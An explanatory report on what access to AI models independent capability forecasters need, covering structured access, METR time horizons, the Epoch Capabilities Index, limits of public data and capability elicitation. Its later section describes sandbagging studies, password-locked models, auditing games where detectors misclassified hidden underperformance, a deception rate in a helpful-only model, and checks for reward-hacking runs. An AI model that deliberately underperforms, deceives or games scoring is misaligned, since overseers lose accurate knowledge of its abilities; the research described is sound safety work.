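# What access to AI models do independent capability forecasters need?

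## What is structured access, and what does a capability forecaster need to know?

A capability forecast is a dated, checkable estimate of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do or will be able to do. Governments use these forecasts to plan regulation, economists use them to estimate economic effects, and AI companies use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Independent forecasters work outside the developers, the companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") models. Two of the best known are METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

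Structured access means that outsiders can use or study a model under set conditions while the developer keeps its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The leading developers mostly keep the weights on their own servers, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Outsiders send inputs to their models and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API). The conditions of access vary widely. A paying API customer has structured access, and so does an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's.

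### How developers make a model, and what evidence each stage leaves

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. The first is pretraining, which produces a base model by training it to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

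Pretraining leaves a trail of numbers behind it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into the model. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the base model's average error in predicting the next token of text that the developer kept out of training. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four equally likely options. Lower is better for both measures. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points during training. Someone who knows how much compute a developer used and what results it got can estimate algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability the developer gets from a given amount of compute.

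In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a checker grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high grades more likely. According to Kaplan, models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants during this stage. Many also learn to write out their working before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, and developers often hide it from ordinary users.

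The evidence from RL is mostly score curves. Microsoft AI (2026) plotted the share of competition mathematics problems, hard programming puzzles and software repair tasks that its model MAI-Thinking-1 solved at the first attempt as training went on. For the first two, it averaged each point over three neighbouring checkpoints to smooth out noise. The company designed the process for "log-linear" climbs, in which the score rises by about the same amount each time training effort is multiplied by a given factor. If this pattern holds, anyone with the first half of the curve can make a fair guess at the second half.

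Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of this second stage, which can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from RL. OpenAI's published figures also show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) concludes from them that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

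Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new AI laws rested on the outdated assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models. That was reasonable at the time, but OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3. A forecaster who watches only one stage of training will eventually miss progress that comes from another.

In the last stage, release, the developer adds instructions, tools and safety filters, then opens the API. Most outsiders can only start measuring at this point, and their results reflect the model together with these additions. The developer usually keeps the loss, compute records, checkpoints and RL curves private.

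### Shevlane's proposal

The idea of structured access comes from Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, who was worried about how developers share finished models. *Sharing Powerful AI Models* describes the dilemma they face. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, researchers can study it freely, but others can misuse it, and nobody can call it back. If the developer shares nothing, outsiders cannot learn enough to check that the model is safe, and its benefits go to waste.

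*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes an option between the two, based on the fact that a model is both information and a tool. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. This takes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them.

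Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers could reach only through an API. OpenAI could approve applications, watch for abuse, cut off offenders and change its rules later. With the earlier GPT-2, OpenAI published the smaller versions first and held back the larger ones, which Shevlane classed as selective disclosure of information rather than structured access.

He thought selective disclosure a poor way to control a dangerous tool, because no amount of "how to" information permits only the good uses. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute code online and had a fully working chatbot.

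Shevlane made an exception for plain facts, such as the number of warheads a country has, because an owner can reveal one and keep the rest private. A forecaster who wants a loss figure or a compute total is asking for this kind of fact and doesn't need to run the model. Such figures cannot help anyone write malware, but they do have commercial value. When OpenAI published its loss figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted by Mowshowitz).

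One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developers, who decide what to allow and may have money at stake. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, including a minimum level of access for outside researchers. He also doubted that open release spreads power evenly, since making handcuffs widely available does not give everyone the power of arrest. The second reply is reasonable about misuse, but it does little for forecasters, who need permission from the companies whose progress they want to measure. Whether they get the access they need depends almost entirely on someone other than the developers setting the terms.

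### Two ways to sort access

"Access" covers so many things that researchers have tried to list them. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sort what an outsider might do with a language model into four categories, and add a fifth for what the outsider might receive:

- **Sampling:** sending prompts and collecting outputs, seeing the logits or token probabilities, and choosing how the system picks each token.
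- **Fine-tuning:** training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.
- **Inspecting:** looking at the weights, or at activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it handles an input.
- **Modifying:** changing those internals while the model runs, for instance by setting one part to zero to see what breaks.
- **Meta:** training data, checkpoints, "families" of related models that differ in size or training, and facts about how the developer built the model.

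Bucknall and Trager coded 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what kinds of model access researchers use. Sampling was enough for much of the work on measuring what models can do, although those papers also made heavy use of model families. The most common complaint, made by eight of the 12 interviewees, was that APIs lacked important information about the models behind them. In one published case, an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method, but credible sources later told him that the developer had not used that method on the model. Forecasters risk the same mistake when they attribute a jump in scores to more compute or better data without knowing what changed.

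The second scheme, from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), covers tests for dangerous capabilities. It grades access to the model, information about the model, and time separately, then combines the grades into three access levels. The paper matches these levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

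| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs only, but including checkpoints, reasoning traces, helpful-only versions and the option to switch off safety filters | Minimal: system prompt, outline of training topics, brief statements about internal tests; more detail on safety measures | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over sampling | Substantial: adds the methods behind internal tests and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
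| AL3 | White-box: adds all activations, logits and gradients (the signals that tell training how to change each weight) | Comprehensive: adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

A helpful-only model is a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Even the lowest access level is generous compared with recent practice, since outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. They know of no outside evaluators who have tried white-box access on a closed model, so the argument for AL3 relies on results from models that anyone can download.

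The scheme's list of information covers training data, deployment settings, internal tests and safety measures, but omits training compute and pretraining loss, a conspicuous gap for a forecaster. An evaluator could reach AL3 and still not know how much compute training the model took. With AL1's checkpoints alone, a forecaster could see a skill appear during training but not know how much compute training had used by then. The omission makes sense given the paper's purpose of finding dangerous abilities in one model before release.

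*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes taxonomies like these as provisional. It also argues against treating access as one scale from closed to open, because more access is not proportionally more useful for every purpose. Forecasting seems a good example, since a single loss curve may improve a prediction about the next model more than complete access to the current model's activations would.

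### Three forecasting questions

How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on what the forecaster wants to predict.

**What can the best existing model do?** The main difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester elicited it poorly, or that a safety filter interfered. Scores from the public API are therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

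**What will an unreleased or future model do?** No outsider can test a model that is still in training. A forecaster can extend the trend in public scores, or use the developer's leading indicators if the developer shares them. Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That forecast still needs an estimate of what reinforcement learning will add, as GPT-4o and o3 showed.

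To tell whether the rate of progress is changing, a forecaster needs a long, consistent series of measurements more than in-depth information about any one model. Public scores can help considerably. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. One of the three was METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The three measures are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the acceleration may be narrower than it looks.

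Private data can reveal a change sooner, or in a different place. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Explaining an acceleration in AI progress is harder than detecting it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal records that outsiders never see. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis). METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance.

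After the assessment came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist replied in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread begun that year. The blogger pointed out that Anthropic's change of pace was already visible in Epoch AI's public index and resembled one at OpenAI in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Perhaps large-scale RL had simply reached Anthropic later. The two explanations imply different forecasts. A late arrival of RL would raise the pace once, to a new steady level, whereas AI that helps build better AI could keep raising it. Public scores show the change of pace, but they are weak evidence about which explanation is right.

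The kinds of evidence line up with the three questions roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Best existing model | Unreleased or next model | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the public API | Main source, but a floor | Only by extending the trend | Good, with a delay |
| Fine-tuning and reasoning traces | Raise the floor; help tell refusal from inability | Little | Little |
| Token probabilities | More precise scores from fewer samples | Some | Little |
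| Checkpoints | Little | Show how skills grow during training | Some |
| Pretraining loss | Weak, because it omits RL | Strong for the base model | Strong for pretraining only |
| Compute records | Weak | Useful alongside past trends | Separate extra compute from better methods |
| Work inside the company | Strong | Strongest: scores of unreleased models | Strongest, especially on causes |

### Forecasting and safety auditing

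Developers give outsiders access mainly for safety audits, which overlap with forecasting but have a different purpose. An auditor asks whether a particular model is safe enough for a particular use, and so needs helpful-only versions, details of the safety filters, and some assurance that the model is not hiding anything. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it sought assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning in its traces. Someone forecasting coding ability, for example, could do without most of this. Other items on METR's list would be useful to both auditors and forecasters: whether OpenAI had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically, and whether the results fitted the trend expected from growth in effective training compute.

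On 5 November 2026 METR published one document of each kind about Anthropic, both based on a single period of access. The acceleration assessment estimated a rate, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged a safety claim. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An auditor can reach a verdict like that by closely studying the models in use on one date. To predict when models will cross the next threshold, a forecaster needs comparable measurements of earlier models and, if possible, of the one still in training.

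## How far can forecasters get with public access alone?

A forecaster with only an API account can give each new model the same tasks and count how many it solves. After a few years, the results form a trend that the forecaster can extend. The two best-known such trends are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR sometimes tests models before their release, but its method works just as well through the public API.

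### How METR measures a time horizon

It is hard to know what a benchmark score of 60% means for real work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed a more intuitive unit, the time that a human expert needs for the same task. METR had found that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The measurement has four steps, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

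1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and software that scores the answer. The version released in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report about four attempts for a typical task. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's value instead.
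3. METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work in steps. After adjusting this setup on a few practice tasks, METR runs the model on each test task, usually six to eight times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring software rather than doing the task.
4. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

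The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length in human time. METR chooses h and β for each model to fit its results as closely as possible. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β), which is always shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

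When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model works alone for two hours.

METR gets a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. In a review of its own statistics, METR (2026) concluded that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

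### How fast the horizon is growing

In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR (2026) recalculated the trend with Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time for the whole period was still about seven months (196 days). Growth looked faster in recent years, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days since 2024.

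Part of this speed-up came from the change of tasks, since the old suite had given 165 days and 109 days for the same two periods. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new suite better but thinks its tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

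| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

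The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite has few hard tasks. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

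Small differences in the doubling time can change a forecast substantially. Suppose the best public model starts at that 16-hour limit. If its horizon doubles every 3.5 months, it will reach about 170 hours after a year, or roughly a month of full-time work. If it doubles every 7 months, it will reach about 53 hours after a year and need a second year to reach 170. METR's interval for growth since 2023 implies a horizon of about 77 to 170 hours after one year.

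Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, ran into this problem in January 2026. Opus 4.5 was then the best model measured, and the long-run trend pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

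Public data could not have shown her which trend to use. Extended from Opus 4.5's horizon over the two and a half months between the releases, the 196-day, 131-day and 89-day trends predict about 7, 8 and 10 hours for Opus 4.6. All three predictions fall inside the interval for that model. Its result was good reason to suspect faster growth, but one more model was not enough to determine the rate.

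### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

METR's horizon covers one family of tasks, but other methods combine public scores from many tests. An early example is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. A scaling law is a formula that links a model's performance to its size or training compute. Researchers usually have to train a series of models to find one, which outsiders can rarely afford at the frontier. Ruan and colleagues instead collected benchmark results for about 100 public models.

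They found that a few underlying factors accounted for nearly all the differences in scores. Within a family of related models, each factor rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = a + b × log(compute).

The values of a and b differed between families, because some developers got more capability from the same compute than others. A second, S-shaped curve linked the capability factors to success on harder tasks. With these two curves, Ruan and colleagues could predict how well GPT-4 would do at multi-step agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests.

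The method predicts one score from other scores or from compute, so forecasters who want to put a date on a capability must also assume how quickly compute will grow. It also assumes that each model family will keep converting compute into ability at a steady rate. Reinforcement learning has made that assumption less reliable, as the large gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also combines benchmarks, but it needs no compute figures. It borrows from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The index gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a, then chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores:

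expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

On the ECI scale, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half on that benchmark. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models took both sets. Once the best models all score 98% on an easy benchmark, a harder one can extend the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to these two. Nguyen and Fithian point out that, because the index combines so many tests, an ECI point has no meaning outside it, unlike an hour of human work.

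To look for acceleration in the ECI and three other measures, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. It judged them mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. For the three measures that had sped up, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely.

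The analysis also could not isolate the cause of the acceleration, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning within the same few months. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not emphasised. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it was a weak test.

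All these measures face a more basic objection. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a claim about the speed of progress needs a scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius. AI capability has no such scale. A rise from 130 to 140 on an index may be a bigger improvement than a rise from 140 to 150, and a straight line on one measure can be a curve on another.

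Nguyen and Fithian found a clear case of this in METR's data. They estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI systems and compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

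This could have inflated METR's faster trends. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so the best models crossed most of this easy stretch during the period that looks fast. But this effect can't be the whole explanation, because the ECI also sped up and does not use human task times. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Scores without the compute behind them

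Public scores are more informative if a forecaster also knows what went into each model. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to build a forecast from public records but audited the records instead. The audit runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 27 closed systems and 35 open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download.

Compute estimates existed for all the open-weight systems but were missing for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Costa found METR time horizons for 26 of the closed systems and none of the open-weight ones. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

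A forecaster can fit a trend line to seven data points but cannot tell from them why the trend rises. More training compute, better algorithms, better data and more computation at answer time could all produce the same slope, and the compute figures are estimates. The forecaster also cannot treat the missing figures as random, because developers choose what to disclose and the newest models are the least documented.

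Costa describes the record as an audit sample, not a census, and the count of seven may be slightly low because it uses only horizons from Time Horizon 1.1. METR had measured a few open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on the older suite, so a forecaster who mixed the two suites would have a few more points. However, horizons from the two suites may not be directly comparable. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both and found that a doubling on the old suite corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one. Detecting a 10% mismatch between the suites would take about 31 shared systems.

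METR was also the source of 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). A flaw in its tasks would therefore affect most of the evidence, and there are few other long-running programmes to check it against. This seems to be the weak point of forecasts built on others' results, which may look independent but share one set of measurements.

### What public scores miss

The most obvious limit of public access is that a developer can use a model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. METR then needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some. Its list of recent models without a time-horizon estimate has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

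If public models trail internal ones by L months and the time horizon doubles every D months, the horizon measured on public models is too low by a factor of 2^(L/D). A three-month lag makes it too low by a factor of about 1.8 on the 3.5-month trend and 1.3 on the seven-month trend. A constant lag does not affect the estimated growth rate, because it delays every point equally, but a changing lag distorts it. If internal models double their horizon every 3.5 months while the lag grows from three months to six over a year, outsiders would see nine months of progress in twelve and measure a doubling time of 4.7 months. They would mistake the growing release delay for a slowdown in AI progress.

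Saturation is a second problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. When a model is near a benchmark's ceiling, odd details in its results can change the estimate of its capability. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve fitted to success rate against task length fell more steeply.

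A strong new model can exceed a trend-based forecast and also be too capable for the existing test to measure precisely. Researchers measured the length of tasks that models can complete without first writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solves nearly every task in the test suite.

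Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into the training data, so that a model may remember solutions instead of working them out. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of it across widely used tests. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. Excluding the public tasks makes little difference for most models, but it reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR asked Anthropic, which said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are genuine, since several of those tasks are optimisation problems, which the model is especially good at. That is plausible, but an outsider without access to the training data cannot check Anthropic's statement.

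Even a clean score can exaggerate how useful a model is. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular test, models repair real software and automatic tests check the result. METR found in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed, according to its *Notes*. A pass rate of 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model delivers a finished piece of work. The rejected changes were not necessarily worthless, since the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would.

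Models also do worse where no program can check the answer. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap may be very large inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from public scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are uncertain because the comparison converts ECI scores into time horizons and the companies' figures cover a different mix of tasks. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon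 grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied, which is more worrying for forecasters. If that continues, public benchmarks will overstate the rate of progress at real work as well as its level.

### Why public data may be enough for broad trends

Most of the errors in METR's method affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If the recorded human time for every task were double the true time, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between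 people shifted them by a factor of 2.3.

For a forecast of when models will reach a given horizon, a 2.3-fold error equals about 1.2 doublings, or four months on the 3.5-month trend and eight on the seven-month one. A government planning for the next several years can tolerate an error of that size. The choice between the two trends matters more, and more data from public models should gradually settle it. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might still change the growth rate itself.

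Forecasters could also see the largest change of pace so far, the arrival of reasoning models, from public scores alone. Public access is probably enough to tell whether AI is improving at coding and mathematics, and whether it is improving faster than in 2023.

It is less clear whether public scores can reveal a new change promptly. OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently broken from its earlier trend, while the ECI and the MCI (an index METR uses in its November update) have not. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The public indices may be lagging, or the loss may be a poor guide to what models can do. Outsiders learned of the discrepancy only because OpenAI chose to publish its loss figures.

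## What do fine-tuning and reasoning traces add?

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because the model may have had a poor prompt, lacked a tool or refused the request. It may also have deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Forecasters with an API account can improve the prompt and tools on their own, but they usually need the developer's help with refusals and sandbagging.

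*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability, which means giving good answers to typical inputs, and possessing it, which means that some reasonable prompt would produce good answers. A prompt that supplies the skill itself, such as one containing a French dictionary in a translation test, doesn't count. A single prompt that works is enough to prove that a model possesses a capability, but the model may still possess it however many other prompts fail.

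METR checked how much the scaffold, the amount of computation and faulty tasks affected its time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was 2 hours 42 minutes. The estimate was below one hour when METR used OpenAI's Codex software as the scaffold instead of its own, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. Allowing more than five million tokens per attempt improved performance only modestly. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, but it raised GPT-5's by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

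Refusals are a bigger problem in fields such as biology and hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes "safe completions", a form of training that teaches the model to answer risky questions in general terms, without the dangerous details. A tester could easily mistake such an answer for ignorance. Testing a helpful-only model with the safety filters off removes this ambiguity, and Charnock and colleagues argue that it helps evaluators better judge the upper limit of a model's dangerous capabilities.

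Helpful-only models can differ from the released version in other ways too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the helpful-only GPT-5 acted deceptively in 28% of test runs, compared with about 4% for the released version. So although helpful-only results are good evidence of what a model can do, they are a poor guide to how the released version will behave.

### Experiments with hidden capabilities

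Researchers know of few natural cases in which a model had a skill that prompting failed to reveal, so Greenblatt and colleagues created some. They trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the hidden skill by fine-tuning, without using the password. They could measure each model's full ability with the password, so they knew how much of it each fine-tuning method recovered.

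Fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Fine-tuning on one subject usually recovered performance on the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

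The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which made many mistakes, the models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full ability, regardless of the number of examples. This seriously limits forecasters, because there may be no correct examples for the hardest tasks.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes replace the examples if there is a way to check answers. In one version, researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in finding errors in code. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that correct solutions to learn from were rare.

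*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods for recovering hidden capabilities. Fine-tuning worked, but activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's activations while it runs, did not. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) offer an explanation in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They found that the accuracy of a model that hides its capabilities stays low until one internal quantity comes close to its level in an honest model, then rises sharply, so a small adjustment in the right direction has no effect.

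Their own method moves that quantity to the honest level. Across 11 locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it closed 94% to 101% of the gap between hidden and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. But such methods require access to a model's internals, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with that access could fine-tune the model instead. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct examples, was still the most widely used approach in November 2026.

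*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test on larger models, which the UK AI Security Institute and two partners ran as a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, including two sandbaggers built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. It trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model convincingly and gave the honest models odd habits to make them look suspicious.

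The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It identified one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbagging. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, but still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than chance.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, which made the sandbaggers hard to identify. That matters less to a forecaster, who mainly needs the restored score, than to an auditor, who has to know which models were sandbagging.

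However, the demonstrations had to match the task. Taylor and colleagues found that examples from tasks where a model was not sandbagging did not help, and neither did training it not to refuse. A forecaster who doesn't suspect that a model has a particular skill would probably never run the training that would reveal it.

All these experiments used artificial locks, which may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. In a small-scale test by Greenblatt and colleagues, unlocking models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that acquired it later. Fine-tuning can also teach new skills, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that the model had the skill all along. This is a greater concern with thousands of demonstrations than with a single one, which is unlikely to teach a model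 to program.

The results suggest that prompting is enough when a model is trying to do the task and the tester has built a good scaffold. Testers need more access when a low score has other causes.

| Why the score is low | What helps | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompt, missing tools or too little computation | A better scaffold and more attempts | Public API |
| Faulty test | Reviewing failed attempts | Public API, though reasoning traces make it easier |
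| Refusal, vague answer or safety filter | Testing a version without these safeguards | Helpful-only model with filters off |
| Sandbagging | Training on correct examples of the same task | Fine-tuning |
| The model does not have the skill yet | Measuring how easily models of different strengths learn it | Fine-tuning, checkpoints and their loss |

### Predicting skills that have not appeared yet

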